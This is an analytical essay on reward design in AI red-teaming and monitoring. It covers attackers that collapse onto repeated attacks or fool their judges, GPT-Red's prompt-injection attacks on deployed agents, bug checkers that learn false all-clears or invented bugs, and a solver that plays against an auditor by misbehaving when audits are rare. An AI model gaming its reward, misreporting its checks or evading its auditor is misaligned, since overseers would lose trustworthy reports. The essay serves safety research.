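
### The hundredth copy

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested the method on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Before any training, their attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew a reply that the judge scored as offensive. They then trained the attacker on the reward

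−log(1 − r),

where r is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. A reply scored at 50% earns about 0.7, and one scored at 99% earns about 4.6. After training, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from the model it started as. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but led to fewer successful attacks. With the strongest penalty they tried, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as effective as questions written by paid people.

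Many newer systems use GRPO, a training method that reinforces whatever scores above the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each attempt's training score is

(r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If three of the four successes are near-copies of each other and the fourth is new, each still scores 1.73, so the copied approach receives three times as much total reinforcement as the new one and will probably fill more of the next group. Once all 16 attempts succeed, every score is zero, and nothing pushes the attacker to try anything else.

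*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much the variety of attacks narrowed in three training runs. The share of goals on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. The paper measured variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The average distance between attacks on the same goal fell by 37–39%, or by 28–32% after a rough adjustment for the attacks getting longer.

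A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined why the attacks became less diverse. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that most resembled an earlier failure, so staying close to what had worked earned more reward. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding only success. The difference in success rates is consistent with that explanation, but Tava ran each set-up only once and did not test a different reward.

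### Paying for new findings

Three hypothetical attackers make 100 attempts each. The first succeeds every time with near-copies of one input. The second tries 100 different inputs, and 20 succeed. The third also tries 100 different inputs, and none succeed. An attempt's novelty is 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt, and in this example it averages 0.05 for the near-copies and 0.6 for the varied inputs.

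| Reward rule | 100 near-identical successes | 20 distinct successes, 80 failures | 100 distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each success | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 for the first success of each kind | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Success + novelty | 105 | 80 | 60 |
| Success + 2 × novelty | 110 | 140 | 120 |
| Success × novelty | 5 | 12 | 0 |

Rewarding only the first success of each kind ranks attackers the way the developer wants. But someone has to decide which successes count as the same kind, and rewards become scarce once the attacker has found the easy cases. A graded novelty score provides more training signal, but if the developer adds it to the success score, failed attacks are rewarded too. With a novelty weight of 1, repetition still earns the most reward. With a weight of 2, an attacker that finds nothing earns more than one that finds a real weakness and repeats it. Multiplying the two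 scores instead gives failed attacks no reward, however novel they are.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used addition. Their reward is

success − β × drift + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × new wording + λ₃ × new meaning,

where drift is the distance from the starting model, and the last two terms compare each input with everything the attacker has written during training. Against a small text-completion model, this produced about as many toxic answers as ordinary training and much more variety. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it produced more toxic answers as well. Simply making the attacker's word choices more random helped less, probably because randomness takes no account of what the attacker has already tried. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to tune the weights so that novelty doesn't dominate.

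Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied instead:

reward = success × closeness to an example × novelty × brevity.

They gave the attacker thousands of goals, each with its own example, so keeping each attack close to its example made attacks on different goals differ from each other. The novelty term compared each attack with the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal. They added the brevity term because the attacker could otherwise raise its novelty score by padding its inputs with arbitrary text.

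The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Variety is the average distance between attacks.

| Attacker's reward | Success rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 |
| Goal-specific success and closeness to an example | 89% | 0.11 |
| The same, plus novelty | 86% | 0.15 |
| The same, with novelty of style only | 79% | 0.14 |

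The attacks were about seven times as varied, but their success rate was ten percentage points lower. The gap between the two novelty rewards is less certain, because success under Hong and colleagues' reward differed enormously between training runs.

Variety scores can also overstate how much attacks differ. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from Hong and colleagues' method scored four times as high as those from success-only training, but looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Distance between embeddings depends partly on topic, so the same trick applied to two topics can look like two tricks. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety of strategy more directly, and found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the strongest alternative it tested. Novelty rewards can also make training unstable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding one sometimes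 produced an attacker that was more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Fooling the judge

If one approach gets a harmful answer on 10% of attempts, and another gets a harmless answer that the judge wrongly scores as harmful on 30%, training favours the second. If the developer then fixes the real weakness, the first approach might drop to 1% while the second stays at 30%. Making the target safer therefore increases the relative reward for fooling the judge.

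Hong and colleagues' results probably include some false positives. Their attacker found 196 inputs to which Llama 2, a Meta model trained to avoid toxic answers, gave replies that the judge scored as toxic. The paper's main text shows four of these replies, with scores from 51% to 94%. The judge gave the highest score to a polite explanation of why a language model could not become a doctor. Another reply, which denied that a Chinese cook has a personal life, is odd and arguably demeaning. Few people would call any of the four seriously toxic, so many of the 196 may be false positives.

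Beutel and colleagues' attackers exploited a different gap. Their success score was the average of two scores, one from a general moderation model and one from a judge that checked whether the answer met the particular goal. An attacker could therefore ignore the goal and still earn half the points, and the attackers largely did. By the goal-specific judge, the success-only attacker never succeeded, and the best of the others succeeded 15% of the time. The high success rates in the table count answers that the moderation model flagged, even if they were unrelated to the assigned goal.

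Crude judges make this worse. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which most of the many reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It estimates that the simple pattern-matching judges supplied with most red-teaming software detect about 90% of real successes but also count about 30% of harmless answers as successes. If 20 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a judge reports 18 of them along with 294 false successes, a precision of 5.8%.

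A stricter judge helps prevent false successes. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 score answers on several criteria and multiplied the scores, so that an answer meeting only one criterion earned little. It also added fixed rules against expected tricks. For example, the part of the reward for the quality of the attacker's input fell to zero if the attacker had started answering the harmful request itself. The best attacker still succeeded on 90% to 91% of goals when tested with a different judge from the one used in training, so mistakes peculiar to the training judge can't explain the result. Tava used the same judge for training and testing and did not have people check the successes, which leaves more room for doubt about the rise to 58–85%.

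### Training the target at the same time

If the target keeps learning, an attack stops earning rewards once the target can resist it. Suppose one approach succeeds 90% of the time and another 20%. If training the target cuts the first to 10%, the attacker earns more reward by switching to the second, even without a bonus for novelty.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Its attacks stayed varied, while an attacker trained alone converged on a few patterns. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a separate attacker and defender in turn and found that the attacker still settled on a narrow set of approaches. They tried two methods of keeping its word choices varied. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

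Tava's follow-up may reconcile these findings. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a fixed target had kept 50% of its original variety, compared with 89% for one whose target was also learning. But in Tava's three earlier runs, which also used learning targets, attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their variety after 24 updates. Updating the target seems to delay this loss without preventing it, so the loss could easily go unnoticed in a short experiment.

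The target's reward also needs careful design, because a target that earned points only for resisting attacks could refuse every request, much as a monitor paid per flag would flag everything. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests. With the stronger of their two attackers, harmful answers on one standard test fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks unlike the attacker's, harmful answers fell only from 39.3% to 24%, and they suspect the attacker's lack of variety is the reason. The target also became somewhat more cautious, answering 89% of one set of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 99%.

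### Attacking deployed agents

OpenAI uses trained attackers against its own products, mostly to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page or email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the company's browser agent. A success could require the agent to take dozens or hundreds of steps, so the reward was rare and came late. To give the attacker more to learn from, OpenAI let it try an input in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions before choosing a final attempt. The company then retrained the agent, giving priority to attacks that still worked.

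OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger system. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a valid failure by the target, and the targets were rewarded for resisting and still finishing the user's task. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as a success. This makes the judge harder to fool, especially when success is an action that leaves a record, such as changing a price. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red*, that the system used computing power on the same scale as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

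GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also got a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. These results are much stronger evidence of real weaknesses than a toxicity score.

OpenAI argues that GPT-Red has to find more varied attacks as its targets improve. Tava's results give some reason to doubt that this continues indefinitely, but Tava used one target at a time, while GPT-Red trained against a diverse group, which Bullwinkel and colleagues had also suggested as a possible improvement. OpenAI's post reports success rates but no measure of variety that would settle the question.

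### What a count of successes can show

Perez and colleagues tested the same chatbot against different attackers. It gave offensive replies to 3.7% of questions from one and over 40% from another, so neither figure measures the chatbot's safety alone. Each also depends on the attacker's reward, the judge and the number of attempts.

Counting repeated attacks on the same weakness can make a repair look much better than it is. If 95 of 100 successful attacks exploit one weakness and the other five each exploit a different one, fixing the first weakness cuts the number of successes by 95% but leaves five of the six known weaknesses in place.

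A judge's mistakes can hide an improvement instead. With the pattern-matching judge, a target that really fails on 20 of 1,000 attempts gets a count of 312, and one that fails on 10 gets 306. In principle, a developer can correct for this with

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate),

which recovers the 2% from a reported 31.2%. But if the judge's false-positive rate were actually 31% instead of 30%, the estimate would drop to 0.3%. Training an attacker against the judge tends to raise that rate, so a figure measured beforehand will be out of date.

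Comparing different targets is harder still, because a judge's mistakes vary between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Two judges often scored its distinctive kind of safe answer as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models, so Claude 2.1 would have looked less safe than it was.

Low attack success rates also need careful interpretation. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, a large improvement on earlier models. That rate is per attempt, so if attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-Red had also finished its training before OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, so it had not been trained against the model it was tested on. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a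 harder test. OpenAI says that further training of this kind has continued to reveal new threats to existing models.

The count matters much less for finding things to fix, since one confirmed attack proves that a weakness exists. The work then shifts to the people who sort the findings. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* warns that a dashboard showing 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security. A developer could have reviewers check a random sample of the reported successes and group the real ones by the weakness they exploit. This would give the developer an estimate of the judge's precision and a list of distinct faults. The developer could then reward the next attacker only for finding faults that are not on the list.

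## AI bug checkers trained with a reward for each bug found

A bug checker does much the same job as a monitor, unlike a red-teaming attacker. It reads someone else's code and either reports a bug or passes the code. Developers can train an AI model for this job by rewarding it for each real bug it finds. How the model treats correct code depends on the reward it gets for passing code and on whether training includes any correct code.

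### OpenAI's critic

In an early attempt at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. Each comment quoted a piece of the code and explained what was wrong with it.

Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in code so that there would be bugs to find, and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the code from 1 to 7 on separate questions: whether the critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it included a nitpick, and whether it included a "fake problem", which was the measure of invented bugs. They also gave each critique an overall score, and were told to favour critiques that were accurate, thorough and concise. A second model learned to predict that score, and its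 prediction became the reward for the model that wrote the critiques. An invented bug therefore lowered the reward only if contractors tended to recognise it as invented.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than contractors reviewing code on their own, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. It also invented more bugs than the contractors did, though fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs.

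McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs and invented more. They controlled this after training, by having the critic write 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest

predicted score + bonus × number of comments.

The bonus works like pay per detection. Suppose one critique has two comments and a predicted score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The four bonus settings tested produced averages of between two and five comments per critique. Which setting was best remained unknown, because comparing them would have required collecting a separate set of training data with each one.

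OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented bugs sometimes led the people rating ChatGPT's answers to make mistakes. CriticGPT also criticised many ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When contractors reviewed those answers again with the critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that it had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. A second reviewer without critiques rated 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The critiques helped reviewers find serious problems, but about three quarters of these flags led to no large change in the rating.

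### Paying for an all-clear that nobody checks

CriticGPT's reward depended on people's judgement. A program can judge a bug report more easily than people can if the report includes an input that makes the code fail. It can't verify an all-clear in the same way, because passing tests doesn't prove that code is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when a developer rewards the all-clear anyway.

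The model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do. If the model answers CORRECT, it receives a reward of b, whether or not the function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program runs the function and a known correct version on that input. The model receives a reward of r if the results differ and nothing if they match.

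Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy functions that work before training. On a buggy function, CORRECT earns b for certain and BUGGY earns pr on average. Training should therefore preserve honest bug reports when

pr/b > 1.

The training method was a form of GRPO, which compares answers within a group. Suppose eight answers about one buggy function are split evenly between BUGGY verdicts and all-clears, and three of the four BUGGY answers give a working counterexample. Each all-clear earns b, set here at 0.3, and each working counterexample earns r. If r is 0.5, the BUGGY answers average 0.375 against a group average of about 0.34, so training reinforces BUGGY. If r is 0.36, they average 0.27 against a group average of 0.285, so training reinforces the false all-clear. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. They calculate that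 including it would lower the threshold on one of their tasks to about r = b.

The ratio pr/b also determines how likely a bug must be for flagging a function to earn more on average than giving an all-clear. A flag earns r only if there is a bug and the counterexample works, so if p is the same for every bug, the probability of a bug must be above b/(pr). This threshold is one half when pr/b is 2 and one third when it is 3. When pr/b is below 1, an all-clear earns more on average even if the function is certain to be buggy. The reward for an all-clear has the same effect as a penalty for a false flag, since a model that flags gives up b.

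Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small open models, a coding model with 3 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, to check functions for bugs. Half of the functions were correct, and each of the others contained one planted error.

| pr/b | Coder: buggy functions reported | Coder: correct functions passed | Phi: buggy functions reported | Phi: correct functions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
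| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The figures are from the end of training, which was step 200 for Phi at 1.25 and step 100 for the rest. Each row after the first shows one run per model, so small differences mean little.

At a ratio of 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs, and the coder reported none after 20 training steps. The reward for a confirmed bug was still about 30% larger than for an all-clear, but this was not enough to keep the models reporting bugs, because more than a quarter of the counterexamples failed while every all-clear was rewarded.

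The rule also held up well when Bottman and Oblomkov tested it on a logic task and on school mathematics, where "I don't know" was the answer that always earned a reward. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, though some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 did not collapse either.

The collapsed models could still tell the two kinds of case apart, because training had changed their verdicts far more than the internal information behind them. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the logic task. After the collapse, the same classifier still separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

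### Why bug reports fall before they recover

At a ratio of 1.25, the simple rule predicts that bug reports will increase from the start. Instead, the share of buggy functions that the coder reported fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps and to zero by step 30. It began to recover only after step 60.

The correct functions caused this dip. On a correct function, CORRECT earns b and BUGGY earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards CORRECT. The push carries over to buggy functions, because the model does not learn its verdict on each function separately. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore add a term, κ, and predict that a training step increases honest reports only when

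p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. In the code experiments,

κ = s × (weight of correct functions) / (weight of buggy functions).

Each function's weight is h(1 − h), where h is the model's probability of answering BUGGY. The weight is 0.25 when the model is evenly split. It is zero when the model always gives the same verdict, because training works by comparing different verdicts within a group. The factor s measures how far training on correct functions shifts the verdicts on buggy ones, relative to training on other buggy functions. It would be 0 if training on correct functions had no effect on those verdicts, and 1 if every update shifted all verdicts equally.

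For the two code models, s was 0.89 and 0.99, and the weights of the correct and buggy functions were nearly equal. κ was therefore just under 1, and pr/b had to be about 2.1 for bug reports to rise from the first step. As the model learns to answer CORRECT consistently for the correct functions, their weight shrinks and κ falls towards zero. The simple rule then applies, and bug reports recover if the model still makes enough of them for training to reinforce.

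Bottman and Oblomkov checked this by training the coder at 1.25 only on buggy functions, which removes κ. The dip disappeared, and after ten steps the coder reported 92% of buggy functions. By step 30, it also called every correct function buggy.

A developer who judged the ordinary run at step 40 would have abandoned the reward before the run recovered. The dip could be much worse for a monitor whose training data resembled real traffic. If 99% of the items were acceptable and each had the same weight as a violation, κ would start at about 99 times s, and the monitor might stop flagging altogether before κ had time to fall.

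### When the reward for a bug is too large

At a ratio of 3, both models reported most of the buggy functions but passed only 45% and 52% of the correct ones. Training increased these false flags, even though a model earned nothing for flagging a correct function, since no counterexample could work, and would have earned b for passing it.

The push now carries over in the other direction. Suppose b is 0.3, the two kinds of function have equal weight, and every update moves all verdicts alike. At a ratio of 3, BUGGY averages 0.9 on a buggy function, 0.6 more than CORRECT. On a correct function, CORRECT earns 0.3 more than BUGGY. The net push on both kinds of function is therefore 0.3 towards BUGGY. At a ratio of 2, the two pushes cancel out. Using their measured values, Bottman and Oblomkov put the tipping point for the code models at about 2.15 to 2.2. The models' results at 2 and 3 fit this,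 although no ratio between them was tested.

Some of the damage may be temporary. The coder passed only 13% of correct functions at step 30 but 45% by step 100. The formula would predict this recovery, because training on buggy functions stops pushing the model to report more bugs once it reports nearly all of them.

A model that is unsure whether a function is buggy should also flag it more readily at a ratio of 3, because the best threshold for flagging is a one-third chance of a bug, compared with one half at a ratio of 2. But this doesn't seem to explain many of the coder's false flags, because the version trained at a ratio of 2 would have received about as much reward under the ratio of 3 as the version trained on it.

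Suppose these two versions of the coder checked 10,000 functions, 100 of them buggy. The one trained at 2 would miss 26 bugs and raise about 2,080 false flags, and the one trained at 3 would miss seven and raise about 5,450. The second would be the better choice only if a miss were at least 177 times as bad as a false flag.

The larger reward would be better if a program could test every counterexample before a person sees it, because false flags on correct functions would then waste only computing time. The coder trained with a reward of 3 gave a working counterexample for roughly 71% of buggy functions, compared with 59% for the one trained with a reward of 2. However, the test in these experiments needed a correct version of each function, and outside training, nobody who had a correct version would need the checker. Without one, a reviewer has to work out what the result should have been,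 unless the function crashes.

### Paying at random

Under the basic rule, only the average payment for a bug report matters. To find out whether the test itself contributes anything, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that paid r at random, whether or not the evidence was valid. The probability of payment equaled the model's success rate before training, so both schemes paid the same on average at the start.

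They ran this comparison on the logic task, where the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. The model earned b for answering that the conclusion follows, even without a valid proof. To earn r, it had to answer that the conclusion does not follow and give a complete list of what does, which a program could check. The "does not follow" answer stood in for a bug report.

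At a ratio of 0.95, the models at first gave fewer and fewer honest reports under both schemes. All four models trained with the real test recovered and ended up giving the honest answer in 68% to 85% of the cases where the conclusion did not follow, while all four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. The lottery did not reward better lists more than bad ones, but the real test rewarded only valid lists, so the models trained with it got better at writing them. Their success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the ratio above 1 while they were still making some honest reports.

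The lottery kept honest reports common when the ratio was above 1, but the lists did not improve. If a reviewer confirmed an AI monitor's flags regardless of their merits, the monitor would likewise keep flagging given a high enough reward, but it would not get better at finding violations.

Bottman and Oblomkov use the improvement in a two-stage schedule. The developer first gives a large reward for verified reports, then cuts r/b once the model's success rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1. On the harder version of the logic task, a first stage that rewarded only verified answers raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. At the lower reward, the original model's ratio was 0.92 and the improved model's was 1.07. Three runs that started from the improved model ended with 78% to 82% honest reports. Three runs that used the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest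 reports, and recovered to only 20% to 47% by the end of training.

A lower ratio in the second stage might also reduce the false flags that a generous reward produces. The logic task is a poor test of this because even high ratios caused few false flags there, and Bottman and Oblomkov have not tried the schedule on code.

### Repairs to code that already works

Developers often train models to fix bugs as well as find them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026), a survey of such training, recommends using tests as the main reward for program repair wherever tests exist, so that the model gets a point if the repaired program passes. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai et al., 2026) found that this reward also teaches models to change code that has nothing wrong with it.

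Researchers trained three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and then asked each to debug 1,512 correct programs. After training on tests alone, the 4-billion-parameter model left 19.3% of the programs unchanged, down from 30.6%. An edit to a correct program is equivalent to a false flag, since the model has acted on a bug that doesn't exist.

Every program in the training set contained a bug, so returning one unchanged always scored zero. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, b was zero and there were no correct programs to counter the incentive to make changes, much as there were none when they trained the coder on buggy functions alone. The test reward also didn't depend on how much the model changed, so rewriting 20 lines to fix one earned the same point as changing only the faulty line.

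After training on tests alone, the 4-billion-parameter model edited more of the correct programs to fix bugs that didn't exist, but it broke slightly fewer of them, 17.8% compared with 19.3% before training. Most of the unnecessary edits left the program working, though a person would still have to review them.

### Adding precision and recall

Zhan and colleagues' remedy was to reward the edit as well as the result. For each known fault, they start from a reference repair, replace its fix for that fault with the model's, and run the tests. If the program passes, the model has repaired the fault. They then find the smallest part of the model's edit that still works. This gives

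recall = faults repaired / faults present,

precision = lines needed for those repairs / lines edited,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

reward = ⅔ × (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + ⅓ × F1.

If the whole program passes its tests, recall counts as 1. When a program has one faulty line, a model that fixes it by changing only that line has an F1 of 1 and earns the full reward of 1. If the model fixes the fault but changes ten lines, its precision is 0.1, its F1 is 0.18 and its reward is 0.73. A model that repairs one of two faults by changing a single line fails the tests but still earns 0.22. In training, Zhan and colleagues put the two parts of the reward on a common scale within each group of answers before adding them, so answers with different F1 scores still get different rewards when the whole group passes.

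| | Before training | Tests only | Tests and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4 billion parameters** | | | |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| Buggy programs repaired | 36.5% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| **9 billion parameters** | | | |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| Buggy programs repaired | 41.2% | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| **27 billion parameters** | | | |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
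| Buggy programs repaired | 72.9% | 76.3% | 79.3% |

Models trained with the combined reward left far more correct programs unchanged than models trained on tests alone, and repaired about as many buggy ones. Their average edit to a buggy program was about three lines, compared with 12 to 14 lines for the two smaller models trained on tests alone.

Neither precision nor recall worked as well alone as the two did combined in F1. In the 4-billion-parameter model, adding only precision to the test score gave very exact edits but cut successful repairs to 52.3%. Adding only recall raised successful repairs to 57.2%, but just 52% of the edit counted as necessary, compared with 65% under the combined reward.

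Models trained with a simpler reward, which subtracted a small penalty for long edits when most answers in a group passed, left 43% to 47% of correct programs unchanged, almost as many as under the combined reward. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model under the combined reward also varied by about six percentage points between training runs. Discouraging large edits may therefore account for most of the improvement on correct code, although models trained with the simpler reward repaired fewer buggy programs at all three sizes.

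*Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) also rewards both precision and coverage, but without a reference answer. An AI agent writes search rules for security flaws, and a second AI model judges which of the resulting flags look real and points out flaws that the rules seem to have missed. The rules' score is the square root of precision times coverage, where coverage is the share of those suspected misses that the agent has since dealt with. The agent can't score well by flagging everything, because precision falls, or by flagging nothing, because the suspected misses remain. A bonus of up to 5% for the first ten flags adds a small reward per detection. The rules averaged an F1 of 0.74 on a standard set of test programs. But a flaw that the second model overlooks doesn't lower the score, so the agent has no reason to look for it.

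F1 also does not reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. In the 10,000-item example, the stricter monitor has an F1 of 0.26 and the looser one 0.09. A reward based on F1 would therefore favour the stricter monitor, even if the principal considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false flag and would do better with the looser one. A principal who knows how bad each kind of mistake is should include that in the reward directly.

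### Correct code in the training set

Zhan and colleagues also tried a more direct remedy, adding 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones and rewarding the model for returning the correct ones unchanged. The two smaller models left 74% and 72% of correct programs unchanged, far more than with the F1 reward. But they repaired fewer buggy programs than models trained on tests alone (50.6% instead of 55.1% for the smaller of the two, and 61.3% instead of 63.9% for the larger).

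In this training set, the developer knew which programs were correct and could reward an all-clear only when it was true. That avoids the fault in Bottman and Oblomkov's scheme, which rewarded a false all-clear as much as a true one. A developer could do the same for a monitor by planting violations among items known to be acceptable.

With a better prompt, the untrained model changed correct programs much less often, but the prompt did not undo the effect of training on tests alone. In the main test, Zhan and colleagues told the models to fix the bugs and labelled every program as buggy, even the correct ones. When they instead asked the models to check first whether there was a bug, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model left 68% of correct programs unchanged, up from 31%. The model trained with F1 reached 72%, so most of its advantage over the untrained model disappeared. The model trained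 on tests alone reached only 51%.

Larger models also invent bugs. With the original prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left 48% of the correct programs unchanged, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 31% unchanged. Zhan and colleagues did not train these two models, so the study doesn't show how either reward would affect models of that size. Bottman and Oblomkov's models were even smaller than the ones Zhan and colleagues trained, with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

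Some evidence comes from more realistic code. Zhan and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter models real software projects in which someone had already fixed the reported problem. The model trained on tests alone broke 13.1% of the projects, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model and 8.9% for the one trained with F1.

A repair model must change the code to earn a reward, while a monitor can flag a problem without saying how to fix it. Tests can also check a repair, but a monitor that flags an agent for hiding its intentions can seldom supply an input that proves it. The monitor's developer would have to rely on human judgement or on planted cases, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. However, CriticGPT learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors had planted.

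## An AI auditor and the model it audits, trained against each other

A bug checker trained on a fixed set of programs faces the same number of bugs however well it does. If the model that writes the programs is learning too, good checking leaves fewer bugs to find, which makes checking less rewarding. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the consequences using the inspection game from economics, then trained two coding models together, a "solver" and an "auditor" that monitors it.

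### The inspection game

For each prompt, the solver either behaves well, for example by admitting that it doesn't know, or behaves badly, for example by giving a plausible wrong answer. The auditor decides whether to audit without seeing how the solver behaved. In the simplest version, an audit always reveals this.

- The solver earns r_A if it behaves well or nobody audits it, and r_M if an audit catches it misbehaving.
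- Misbehaving also brings the solver a gain of Ω, audited or not. Earlier training can create such a gain, for example if people tended to approve confident wrong answers.
- The auditor earns r_catch for catching a violation, loses r_fp for auditing a good answer, and pays r_audit for every audit.

Let g be the probability that the solver behaves well and a the probability that the auditor audits. Misbehaving pays the solver when Ω is larger than a(r_A − r_M), its average loss from being caught. An audit brings the auditor

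(1 − g) × r_catch − g × r_fp − r_audit

on average. If the solver always behaved well, audits would only cost the auditor, so it would stop auditing. The solver would then misbehave, the auditor would start again, and the solver would go back to behaving well. Neither side can gain by changing only when each is indifferent between its two options. Setting the auditor's average gain to zero gives g, and setting the solver's gain equal to its loss gives a:

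g = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

a = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

This combination is called a mixed equilibrium because both sides mix their options at random. It exists when the penalty gap r_A − r_M exceeds Ω and the reward for a catch, r_catch, exceeds the amount deducted for an audit, r_audit. The table starts from r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1, r_fp = 0.5, r_A = 1, r_M = −1 and Ω = 0.5, and changes one reward at a time.

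| | Solver behaves well | Auditor audits |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 60% | 25% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 2 | 76% | 25% |
| Cost of auditing a good answer doubled to 1 | 45% | 25% |
| Solver's payoff when caught cut from −1 to −4 | 60% | 10% |
| Solver's gain from misbehaving doubled to 1 | 60% | 50% |

In the long run, each side's rewards affect only what the other side does. Suppose the solver's payoff when caught drops to −4 while the auditor is still auditing a quarter of answers. Misbehaving now loses the solver 1.25 on average and gains it 0.5, so it behaves better. But if the solver behaves well 80% of the time, each audit loses the auditor 0.3 on average, so the auditor cuts back until it audits only 10% of answers. Misbehaving is then as attractive as it was before the penalty increased. The heavier penalty reduces audits by 60% but doesn't prevent any violations in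 the long run.

Doubling the reward for a catch instead reduces violations. Auditing becomes profitable at the old violation rate, so the auditor audits more and the solver misbehaves less. Violations fall until an audit only breaks even again, which happens when 24% of answers are violations. The auditor can then return to auditing a quarter of answers, because that is still enough to cancel the solver's gain from misbehaving.

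The violation rate in this game, 1 − g, equals the auditor's flagging threshold. If auditing costs nothing, the rate is r_fp/(r_catch + r_fp), the same formula as for a monitor that earns w for a confirmed flag and loses f for a rejected one. The solver can misbehave up to the rate at which an audit becomes worthwhile. In the example, reducing violations to 5% would take a catch reward of 11.5, and reducing them to 1% would take 59.5.

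### A judge that makes mistakes

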